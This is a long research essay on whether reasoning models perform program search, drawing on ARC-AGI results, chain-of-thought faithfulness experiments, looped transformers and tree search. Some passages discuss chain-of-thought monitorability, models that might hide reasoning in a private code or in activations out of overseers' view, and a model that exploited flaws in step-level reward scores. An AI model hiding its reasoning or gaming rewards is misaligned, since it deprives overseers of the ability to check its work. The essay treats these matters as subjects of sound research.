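The trace alone doesn't show what the rule was. Shifting every row two cells to the right, with cells that fall off the edge coming back on the left, and then painting the nonzero cells red would give the same three rows. But on a row of 1 1 0, flipping gives 0 2 2 and shifting gives 2 0 2. ARC-AGI grades only the final grid, so a correct answer doesn't show which kind of chain produced it.

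To support Chollet's claim, a chain of thought must both state a rule and apply it. Steps without a stated rule would fit his reading, but they would fit retrieval equally well, since the model might be running a procedure already stored in its weights. A stated rule alone isn't enough either, because the answer may not come from it. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026), a study of visual puzzles, warns that a model may claim to separate spirals from non-spirals while relying on some other cue. Experiments that alter the written text can test whether it determines the answer.

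A chain of thought can give the rule step by step instead of stating it in full at the start. For example, a model might write that it will flip the grid, write out the flipped grid, write that it will repaint it, and write out the result. The chain then contains two named operations that would work on any grid, which would count as a program in Chollet's sense. But the combination also has to be new to the model, and you can't tell whether it is by reading the chain.

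### Can ordinary language carry a program?

English lacks the precision of a programming language, so can an English sentence do a program's job? *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with people. It defines a natural program as instructions that one person can write and another can follow to produce a specific output. Its dataset, LARC, covers 400 ARC tasks.

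One participant, the describer, saw a task's examples and wrote instructions in words. Another, the builder, used those instructions to draw the output for a new input grid without seeing the examples, so the builder could learn the rule only from the text. For 354 of the 400 tasks (88%), at least one description enabled a builder to draw the correct output.

That figure is for the best description of each task. Describers could see earlier descriptions that had passed a first check, and could improve on them. On average, builders produced the right grid only about half the time. Some of those failures must have come from poor instructions and others from careless building, so people too are far from perfect interpreters of English programs.

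The successful descriptions contained a lot besides instructions. Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases and found that remarks on what to look for, and checks that the builder was on the right track, were each about as common as the steps. Describers apparently expected their words to be ambiguous. Program-synthesis software of the time could do almost nothing with such text, solving at most one of 183 test tasks from the words alone and at most 22 when it also had the examples. A human reader who knew what "bump into" means could follow the descriptions, and language models are the first software with a comparable vocabulary.

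### How reliable is the interpreter?

A language model carries out a program by predicting tokens, and any prediction can go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself, it gets through t steps with probability p^t. Sinha and colleagues turn this around to find the length H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

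For a success rate of one half, this gives:

| Errors per step | Steps before success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 |

Small improvements in accuracy therefore make a large difference to the length of program a model can run. They also matter for ARC, where the largest grids have 900 cells. A model that knows the right rule but gets one cell in 1,000 wrong will produce a perfect grid of that size only about 41% of the time, so a failed task doesn't prove that the model lacked the rule.

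Sinha and colleagues measured this on their word-adding task, which gives the model the whole procedure and leaves it only the execution. The longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be making about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models, and adding is an easy kind of step, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to other programs.

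They also found that errors are not always independent. When models without reasoning training did the task over many turns, they made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and so did larger models. Qwen3 reasoning models did not become less accurate in this way, even when all their previous answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to aim for success instead of continuing the existing pattern. Another possible reason is that the software removes old chains of thought between turns.

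Results are worse when later steps depend on earlier ones in irregular ways. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models with published weights two starting numbers and a list of arithmetic steps, such as "S5 = S4 / S2". Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. It was about 24 percentage points lower when a step could refer to values from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. The models almost never recovered after giving a wrong first answer. The average includes some very small models, but Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, also lost more than 55 points between the shortest and longest lists.

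Random errors are less damaging to the program-search reading than a collapse in reasoning would be, because a processor that occasionally flips a bit is still running a program. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and shuffled the disk labels to rule out memorized solutions. Accuracy fell with length as you would expect if small random errors were adding up, with no sign of a collapse in reasoning.

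Repetition is also a standard way to correct random errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split such a task into single steps, had models vote on each, and accepted an answer once it was a set number of votes ahead. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake. If each vote independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion, even in the worst case, where all the wrong votes agree. But ordinary software did the splitting and counting, so the result doesn't show that one long chain of thought can be this reliable.

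Voting won't correct the mistakes a model makes every time. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave open-weight coding models the formal rules of a programming language and asked whether programs would run or fail. Accuracy dropped sharply when the rules swapped or disguised familiar keywords, because the models relied on what they had learned about ordinary code. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 became substantially worse at predicting the output of short programs after changes to the inputs or rewrites that preserved the program's meaning. An interpreter that replaces unfamiliar instructions with familiar ones is a serious problem for Chollet's claim, because he cares about new programs.

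The transformer architecture is capable of better. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), a transformer trained specifically to interpret a small programming language called MicroPy predicted every step correctly on tasks held out from training. Claude Opus 4.7 did not match it on a sample of 996 steps, even with the language's source code and the ability to write its own tools. The test scored steps one at a time, so it doesn't measure how errors build up over a long run.

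### What the theorems leave out

The theorems are about what some set of weights could compute. They don't show that training will find those weights. Brösamle and Eckstein say their results don't guarantee learnability, and they point out that transformers are hard to train on automaton tasks that transformers can provably express.

Most of the experiments that support the theory make learning easier than it is for a reasoning model, because they supply the intermediate steps. Li and colleagues and Feng and colleagues trained their transformers on correct steps worked out in advance, and Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search algorithm on Sudoku puzzles. RLVR rewards the final answer and leaves the model to find the steps. A model trained that way might learn to write and run new programs, or it might learn which familiar solution to recall, and the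 theorems are compatible with both.

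## Does the written reasoning do the computing?

If a chain of thought is a program in ordinary language, changing a step that the answer depends on should change the answer. If the text only helps the model recall something, wrong or meaningless text might work almost as well. Researchers have tested this by training models on the wrong text, replacing the steps with dots, cutting chains of thought short and swapping out single sentences. On some tasks the content of the text hardly matters, apparently because the model can compute the answer inside its layers. The content does matter in long calculations, where the model needs the text to carry its intermediate results.

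### Training on the wrong reasoning

Software can't reliably check pages of English reasoning step by step, so Kambhampati's group used mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to write the log of an A* search, followed by a path through the maze. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest total of steps from the start plus estimated steps to the goal. The log records each cell that A* adds to the list or finishes with, so a program can replay it and find any illegal step.

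The team trained one set of models on 500,000 mazes with correct logs. For another set, they shuffled the logs, so each model learned to write the log of an unrelated maze and then the correct path through its own. On mazes made of corridors without loops, a model trained on paths alone solved 10% of the test problems, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct logs and 83.3% for the one trained on shuffled logs. On cave-like mazes, the shuffled-log model solved 89.1% and the correct-log model 56.2%. The shuffled-log models never wrote a log that was valid for the maze they were solving.

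Reinforcement learning raised accuracy without making the reasoning more correct. After further training with DeepSeek's method, the accuracy of the cave model trained on correct logs rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its right answers that came with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The corridor model trained on shuffled logs reached 99.5% accuracy. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and shuffled logs, a small share of shuffled logs lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as that share approached 100%. They therefore suspect that consistent text matters more than correct text.

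A log from another maze can't contain intermediate results for the maze being solved, so the shuffled logs must help in some other way. Learning to write them may teach a model how mazes work in general, and the extra tokens may give it more room to compute. Finding a path also needs few stages of computation in principle, because a model could work out which cells are one step apart, then two, then four. Ten doublings would cover routes of up to 1,024 steps, which is more than the grid's 900 cells.

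The experiment shows that a model can learn to solve this task without meaningful text, but not that a model with meaningful text ignores it. The corridor model trained on correct logs wrote a fully valid log for 97.7% of the mazes it solved. In a separate test on problems longer than any in training, that figure fell to 51.8%, and accuracy fell to 16.2%. But one illegal step makes a log of several thousand tokens invalid, so some of the invalid logs may have been almost entirely correct.

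### Dots in place of steps

Text with no content can also help a model answer correctly. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to decide whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. On longer lists, models that wrote a row of dots before answering did much better than models that answered immediately.

The dots help because each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 possible groups of three. With enough dots, the model can test different groups at different dots and collect the results at the end. But every dot is the same token regardless of what the model has just computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Dots therefore help with work that splits into independent pieces. They would add no stages in the shell game, where the effect of each swap depends on where the ball was before.

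Pfau's models learned to use the dots only after training on examples designed for the purpose. A general language model doesn't seem to have this ability without such training. When Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a model's chain of thought with dots in 2023, its accuracy did not improve. They also cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. On some tasks this often changed the answer, but on others the answer depended little on the written reasoning.

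### Measuring whether an answer depends on its reasoning

These older experiments don't show what reinforcement learning does to a model's use of its text. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this before and after training. They stop a chain of thought after k tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability p_k of the answer it gives after the full chain. If the full chain has T tokens, its causal importance is

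CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives its final answer a probability of 90% throughout the chain, the score is 0. If the probability is 10% for the first half and 90% for the second, the score is about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms.

Another measure tests whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to follow. Yu and colleagues remove the answer from the text, then give the reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. If GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times, they count the reasoning as sufficient.

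One study applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a causal importance below 0.1. RLVR rewards the final answer, so a model isn't penalized for writing reasoning that it doesn't use.

A low score can also mean that the model found the answer early and spent the rest of the chain checking it. Most of the cuts would then make no difference, even though the first few lines were essential. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of the model to answer directly. This copy was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average on tasks where the reasoning had scored low on both measures, which shows that the model hadn't needed the text there. On tasks where the reasoning had scored high on at least one measure,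 the version that wrote it out was 18 points more accurate.

With RLVR alone, the model learned shortcuts on some tasks where useful written steps would have worked better. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks where causal importance was near zero and first trained the model on worked explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. With 64 or more explanations per task, causal importance rose to about 0.4 during the reinforcement learning that followed. Final accuracy was 50% to 63% with the larger sets of explanations, compared with about 30% without any. These are small models without earlier reasoning training, so the proportions may be quite different in a large reasoning model.

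### When a model needs the text

An ordinary transformer can return a result to its lower layers only by writing it down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought.

We can use this argument to predict when the text will matter, and the experiments in the previous section are consistent with it. Sinha and colleagues' models could add up long lists only when they wrote out their work, and Li and colleagues' transformers did poorly when they couldn't read back their own intermediate results.

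A long chain of thought can still contain plenty of text that doesn't affect the final answer. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues looked for the sentences that affect it most. They cut off a reasoning model's solution to a mathematics problem just before a given sentence and had the model continue many times. Then they compared the final answers when the model wrote that sentence with the answers when it wrote one with a different meaning. The most influential sentences were usually plans, such as a decision to convert a number to another base first, or sentences where the model reconsidered earlier steps. Routine calculations tended to have less influence.

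Influential planning sentences fit the program-search reading well. A sentence that sets the method changes the steps after it, much as a line of code does. Kambhampati could reply that a sentence like "convert it to decimal first" is only a cue that brings up a stored conversion procedure. Replacing the sentence shows that the model uses it, but not whether the model follows it as an instruction or responds to it as a cue.

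A model might also learn a private code in which an innocent phrase stores an intermediate result, so that the program is in the text but can't be understood by reading the words in their ordinary sense. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the company has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary or unrelated text. If that is right, the simplest explanation for why long chains of thought help is that the model uses the intermediate results it writes down.

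### Looped transformers and GPT-6 Astra

Latent reasoning is computation that a model does in its internal activations without writing it down. Every transformer does some of it each time it produces a token. The amount depends partly on how many stages of computation the model runs before writing a token, and there are two ways to add stages.

A developer can give a model more layers or run the same layers several times. A model that reuses its layers this way is a looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer. Suppose a model has two opening layers, a middle block of four, and two closing layers. Running each layer once gives eight stages. If the middle block runs eight times, taking its own previous output as input, the model has 2 + 8 × 4 + 2 = 36 stages and no extra weights. It writes nothing between loops, but passes along a list of numbers for each token, which people sometimes call "neuralese".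 The academic model Huginn ran its block up to 64 times per token.

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used this design in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reports that it applies to part of the model. OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, complained that the story had caused undue alarm. They said the company had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stayed readable.

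Pachocki also said, in a statement reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra's computation is far shallower than that of a model that loops hundreds of times. A 32-layer model that loops twice has the same number of stages as an ordinary 64-layer model.

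But doubling the depth may matter more than it sounds. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can solve tasks twice as long without writing out its reasoning, where a task's length is the time it takes people. On that estimate, a model with twice as many layers could solve tasks about six times as long. The researchers who made the estimate aren't confident in it, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

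OpenAI has not published the number of loops, but a guess in the same discussion is three or four. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted there, asks whether OpenAI could easily increase the number later, since a low number now would also fit Pachocki's statement. It is also unclear what information each loop can use. In some looped designs, the early loops for a new token can use results from the late loops for previous tokens. Information then passes from late loops back to early ones without going through a written word, so a limit on the depth per token no longer limits the depth of the whole calculation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a measure that would account for this, based on how much computation happens in series between points where information passes through meaningful natural language.

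A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and Astra does, though it may write less. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that the model does less of its thinking out loud. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) doubts that the loops are the cause, because more capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write less. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the more capable Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol's reasoning is harder to interpret.

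Astra can do a lot without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tests the model on tasks of different lengths with the chain of thought turned off. It estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human roughly 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. The improvement included tasks that need several dependent steps, among them ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

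Rohan Subramani found a similar jump on questions that require a model to combine several facts, for example by finding a country, then its largest city, then that city's mayor. Without a chain of thought, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed on some kinds of questions. Neither result shows how the model reaches its answers. A better memory, better use of each layer and additional loops could all contribute to the improvement.

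### Hidden reasoning and unwritten reasoning

A user who sees only a reasoning model's answer can't tell whether the model wrote a chain of thought. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, wrote long chains of thought that the product hid. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI hid them mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look acceptable. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it. OpenAI's staff could still read the hidden text, edit it and test whether the answer changed.

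If a model reasons without writing out the steps, there is no natural-language program to check. Researchers can record and alter the model's activations, but they first have to work out what the numbers represent. Hiding a chain of thought that the model does write limits who can check the program-search claim, but doesn't change what the model is doing.

Models seem to need less written reasoning than before, without any change of architecture. Pachocki writes that with better pre-training, models are becoming "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". A task that needed a page of working in 2024 may need a few lines in 2026 and none later. The mathematical limit on what a model can do without writing still applies, but it is rising, and a growing share of ordinary questions falls within it.

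### In what language is the program?

Chollet claimed that o3's program was in its written chain of thought. That account still holds for long tasks on ordinary transformers, where the model has to read back results from the text and a different plan leads to a different answer. It doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. Yu and colleagues' model learned many tasks without using its text, and Astra solves some ARC-AGI puzzles with its chain of thought turned off. If Astra assembles a new program for one of those puzzles, it does so in its activations.

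A broader version of the claim is that a reasoning model searches over programs in whatever medium it computes in. Chollet's earlier account of prompting suggested this, because the vector programs he described were operations on lists of numbers rather than words. The broader claim is compatible with everything in this section, including the shuffled logs, the dots and the loops, but it is harder to test. A reader can find an error in a written plan, and a researcher can replace the plan and see what happens. For activations, researchers would have to find several candidate programs and show that the model rejects one of them for a reason. Without that evidence, "program search" might mean nothing more specific than a large network computing an answer.

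## Do reasoning models search, or do they follow one path?

A long chain of thought often tries an approach, drops it and tries another, so reasoning models search in an everyday sense. But they search unsystematically, repeating some attempts and overlooking possibilities. Chollet suspected a stronger kind of search in o3, with an evaluator guiding the model through a tree of possible chains, but there is no public evidence for it. When OpenAI gave o3 about 170 times as much computation on ARC-AGI-1, the model made more attempts at each puzzle, but the attempts did not get longer.

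### Three methods that people call search

In the 24 game, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. For 12, 13, 2 and 8, one solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). A tempting first move is 12 × 2 = 24, but the player must still use 13 and 8, and no way of combining them with that 24 makes 24 again.

In a tree search, separate software prompts the model for several possible first moves. An evaluator scores the numbers left after each move, and the software continues from the most promising positions. When a branch fails, the software restores an earlier position exactly and tries another move. AlphaZero plays board games this way.

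Independent sampling is simpler. The software runs the model on the same question many times and picks one of the answers, for instance by majority vote. Each run starts without the results of earlier runs, so ten in a row can waste effort on the same step, such as 12 × 2.

A model that backtracks tries alternatives within one chain of thought. It writes that 12 × 2 does not lead to a solution, then tries something else. No outside software tracks these attempts, so the text is the only record of them. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as search that a developer has moved into the model's parameters, for example by training it on the logs of a search algorithm.

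Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, point out that repeated sampling would, in theory, eventually find anything a tree search can. Tree search is more efficient because it can abandon a bad attempt early and reuse the good steps. They cite an experiment on the 24 game in which tree search was nearly four times as efficient as independent sampling.

### What o3 did with more computation

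ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 tasks at two settings that OpenAI chose. Dividing the total tokens by the number of tasks and samples gives the length of an average attempt:

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per sample | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
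| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |

The whole increase in tokens came from taking more samples. If o3 had used the larger budget to explore each puzzle more deeply, the samples would have been longer. The extra samples solved about 12 more tasks, at roughly $38,000 per additional task.

On the 400 public tasks, o3 averaged about 46,000 tokens per sample at the smaller setting and 23,000 at the larger one. ARC Prize doesn't explain the drop. The samples may have been shorter, or o3 may have stopped before reaching 1,024 samples on some tasks, but neither would suggest a deeper search.

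Most of the tokens that Chollet put down to search therefore seem to have gone into separate attempts at the whole puzzle.

The arithmetic can't show what happened within a sample, because a tree search could also use 56,000 tokens. The published times are consistent with one. The smaller setting took 1.3 minutes per task. If its six samples ran in parallel, each produced more than 700 tokens a second, which is very fast for a single chain written one token at a time. A sample might therefore have combined several shorter chains, or the time might be an average over puzzles that o3 worked on simultaneously.

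OpenAI's description was simpler than Chollet's. On the day of the announcement, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was just a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training. This makes a tree search inside the model unlikely, but doesn't explain how OpenAI chose among 1,024 answers.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose o3 produces the right grid in 1% of its samples and a particular wrong grid in 10%. A majority vote over 1,024 samples will almost certainly pick a wrong grid. An evaluator that recognizes the right grid needs it to turn up only once. The chance of that in k samples is

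1 − 0.99^k

which is about 6% for six samples and more than 99.99% for 1,024. With a good evaluator, repeated sampling is a real program search, though a crude one. With a vote, it can only settle on what the model already tends to say. ARC Prize didn't report which method OpenAI used.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek tried a search similar to the one Chollet had in mind, but *DeepSeek-R1* lists it among the company's unsuccessful attempts. The paper also lists a related method, in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning. That method failed partly because it is hard to say where one step of general reasoning ends, and harder to judge whether a step is correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit flaws in the scores.

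For the tree search, DeepSeek split answers into steps and trained a value model to estimate whether a partial answer would lead to a correct one. The search used these estimates to find solutions. The team then trained both the value model and the model that wrote the answers on those solutions, and repeated the process. AlphaZero was trained in much the same way.

In chess, a position usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a text can continue in far more ways than any search could try. DeepSeek therefore limited how many continuations the search considered at each point, and the search sometimes got stuck with mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train well, and since it guided every step, its mistakes affected the whole search.

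*DeepSeek-R1* says that these failures don't prove the methods can't work, and that tree search can still improve a finished model's answers with a good value model. *DeepSearch* (2025) later used tree search during the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and attributed part of the improvement to systematic exploration. Its search chose the next branch from anywhere in the tree instead of starting from the top each time.

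DeepSeek-R1 writes one chain of thought from beginning to end. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for o1. A model can therefore reach o1's level in competition mathematics without tree search, whether or not OpenAI used it for o1.

A single long chain also seems to solve problems that repeated short answers can't. On 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1's single chain but barely improved the score. DeepSeek attributes this to independent answers being unable to build on one another. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one long chain, because GPT-4o is a different model and lacked R1's training.

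Xiang and colleagues report a fairer comparison, in which a model did better by revising its earlier solutions one after another than by drawing the same number of independent samples. They also reproduce DeepSeek's data for an R1 model, where longer chains used a small token budget more efficiently than voting over many samples, but voting caught up at larger budgets.

### Teaching a model to search in writing

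A language model can learn to write out a search as text. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Stream of Search (SoS)* using Countdown, a version of the 24 game in which the target changes. In one problem, the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44. A solution is 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12, and 30 − 12 = 18.

The team trained two small transformers from scratch on 500,000 problems. One was trained only on the steps of a correct solution, and the other on the complete log of a search, including the operations tried, the numbers left and any returns to an earlier position. The logs came from 12 conventional search programs that used rough rules to decide which branches to pursue. Only 57% of the logs reached a solution.

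On new sets of numbers, the model trained on correct solutions solved 25.73% of the problems. The model trained on search logs solved 51.27%, although it had seen far fewer correct answers. Since it had to keep track of the numbers itself, it made about two arithmetic errors per search. It also mixed the methods of the 12 programs rather than copying any one of them.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the second model further on whether its answers were correct. It solved about 36% of the training problems that the original searches had missed, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 programs could solve. They took this as a sign that a model might discover new ways of searching.

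The problems in the harder set are small enough for a computer to try every sequence of moves almost instantly, which makes solving them less impressive. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows four operations, so there are 24 possible first moves. Each is followed by 12 possible second moves and then four third moves, for 1,152 sequences in all. The 12 programs failed because their rules discarded the branches that contained the solution. Xiang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the model's search more accurate and efficient, but that the model had not found a new search algorithm.

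General language models pick up some of these habits from ordinary text. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) trained two models of about three billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results, backtrack, set subgoals and work backward from the target, while Llama rarely did.

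When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. Examples that ended in a wrong answer helped about as much as correct ones, so Llama can't have gained much from memorizing the answers. It needed a way of working through problems that reinforcement learning could then improve.

### What the chains of o1 and R1 look like

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it trained o1 on search logs. Xiang and colleagues suspect it did, because published solutions leave out most of the thinking. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around a set of points. The solution fits in a few sentences and needs no advanced mathematics, but only a handful of the 600 or so contestants found it. According to Xiang and colleagues, those contestants experimented with the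 geometry, while most of the others tried standard methods that failed. A model trained on the finished solution gets no examples of the experiments or the failed attempts.

Xiang and colleagues use the term "meta chain-of-thought" for a record of this hidden process. To see whether reasoning models write such a record, they compared how several models solved a single mathematics problem. The o1 chain jumped between ideas, returned to earlier points and repeated derivations. R1 moved more smoothly and checked its work often. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved the problem correctly, then started over and wrote a new solution.

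Xiang and colleagues also ran a real tree search on the same problem with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary language model, and wrote out its moves as one long text. That text had the same abrupt jumps and repetitions as the o1 chain. They propose that OpenAI trained o1 on examples of search, so its text resembles them. They don't claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers.

R1-Zero weakens this argument because it learned to check and restart even though DeepSeek gave it no search logs. A single problem is also weak evidence of how a model usually works.

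The experiment shows how expensive a good evaluator can be. To judge a partial solution, the software had Gemini finish it 128 times and counted how many of the results matched the known answer. A single tree used up to 20 million tokens, which cost about $100 and took about half an hour. This method can produce training data, but it only works on questions whose answers are already known.

Two reasoning models did more work on harder problems, where it was more likely to help. You wouldn't expect this if the signs of doubt in their chains were all mere imitation of a person thinking aloud, though some could be. R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. When Xiang and colleagues trained a model to decide how many solutions to attempt, it averaged 2.45 attempts on the easiest problems and 5.84 on the hardest. But the best version was only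 2% more accurate than the model they started from.

*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the words that open each reasoning step, such as "wait", "so" and "then", in small models that had learned to reason from R1's outputs. Replacing the models' choices with random ones lowered average accuracy by 3 to 4.3 percentage points, so the models chose modestly better than chance.

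A larger model was better at choosing how to start each step. When Ling and colleagues had it write only the first token of each step, 2.9% of the text, and had a smaller model write the rest, accuracy rose by 6.2% on average. They then built a system that pauses after each step, tries every opening word on a list and scores the options before continuing. It improved accuracy by 3.5 to 4 points and shortened the chains by more than 22%. Without this system, the models committed to the next step without comparing alternatives. Some of the improvement may have come from more chains finishing before the test's 4,096-token limit.

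### How systematic is the search?

Backtracking is only one part of a good search. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call a search systematic if every move is legal, it reaches a solution, and no step is superfluous, meaning that each step leads toward a solution or helps rule out a dead end.

Conventional software can do this by keeping a list of visited positions, a list of positions still to try, and a copy of each position it may return to. A reasoning model has only its text, which may contain all of this information, but the model has to find it among thousands of tokens.

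Lu and colleagues calculate what happens if a model sometimes overlooks a branch. Imagine a tree that divides in two at each level, with d levels and m solutions at the bottom. If the model keeps a branch in view with probability q each time, its chance of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With a 10% chance of overlooking a branch, so that q = 0.9, this gives:

| Levels | One solution | Ten solutions |
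|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 6% |

A model with this flaw would score almost perfectly on short problems with many solutions but fail badly on longer ones, even if it never made a calculation error. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but in a real tree several may sit on the same branch, and the model would miss them all at once. The formula would then overestimate the model's chance of success.

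Lu and colleagues gave six models, including o3 and R1, eight kinds of task with rules for how to write down each step, so that software could compare the steps with a correct solution. In the 24 game with 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model calculated 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 and later tried it again, but still found a solution. Another alternated between two failed ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Some models used a number twice, went back to the wrong position or left a list of possibilities half finished. Lu and colleagues also saw models drop promising approaches partway through, but couldn't reliably measure how often this happened.

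Their main measurement came from a task that asks for every ordering of a list. As the number of orderings grew, all six models covered a smaller share of them, and the smaller models declined sooner. However, the task requires a model to write out every ordering, and a list of eight different items has 40,320, which would not fit within the 32,768 tokens that the three smallest models could use. The task is also stricter than most problems, which usually require only one solution.

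*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found similarly mixed results in a game where players combine elements to discover new ones. R1 performed nearly as well as people and wasted fewer moves than ordinary language models on combinations it had already made. But it tried more combinations that failed than people or o1 did.

These results come from small models or models from 2025, and newer models may search better. A model can also avoid much of the problem by writing a program that lists the possibilities, so that ordinary software does the search.

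### Would a program synthesizer pass the same test?

Some program synthesizers would fail too. Suppose exactly one of 256 equally likely programs is right. A synthesizer that tries them in order needs 128.5 tries on average and never more than 256. One that draws programs at random from the prior needs 256 on average, because it keeps drawing programs it has already tested. After 256 draws, it has tried only about 162 different programs and still has a 37% chance of having missed the right one.

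The random synthesizer isn't systematic by the standard of Lu and colleagues, because it repeats itself and can't guarantee success within any fixed number of tries. Levin's search also repeats work, because it restarts every program each time it doubles the time budget. Both are still program searches, so repeated attempts in a chain of thought make a search less efficient but don't show that the model isn't searching.

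A more important difference is that the random synthesizer's draws are independent, so any program with a reasonable probability will eventually turn up. In a chain of thought, each attempt depends on the text before it. This helps if the model learns from a failed attempt, but it can also trap the model in one way of looking at the problem.

R1's results suggest that it both searches and follows one path. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that long chains sometimes get stuck on a wrong approach, and that starting again can help. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a single chain solved about 24 on average. For 27 problems, at least one of 64 chains was correct, and a majority vote gave the right answer to 26. A better evaluator could therefore have gained only one more problem from those chains. All 64 chains failed on the other three problems, where more samples would help only if the model had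 a reasonable chance of producing a correct solution.

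## Does reinforcement learning find new ways of reasoning or select old ones?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces at least occasionally. On ordinary mathematics and coding benchmarks, it mainly teaches the model to solve on the first try problems that the base model would solve at least once in a few hundred tries. In controlled experiments, it has also produced procedures that the base model almost never writes, but only when the base model already knew their parts and had some practice combining them.

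### Why the curves can cross

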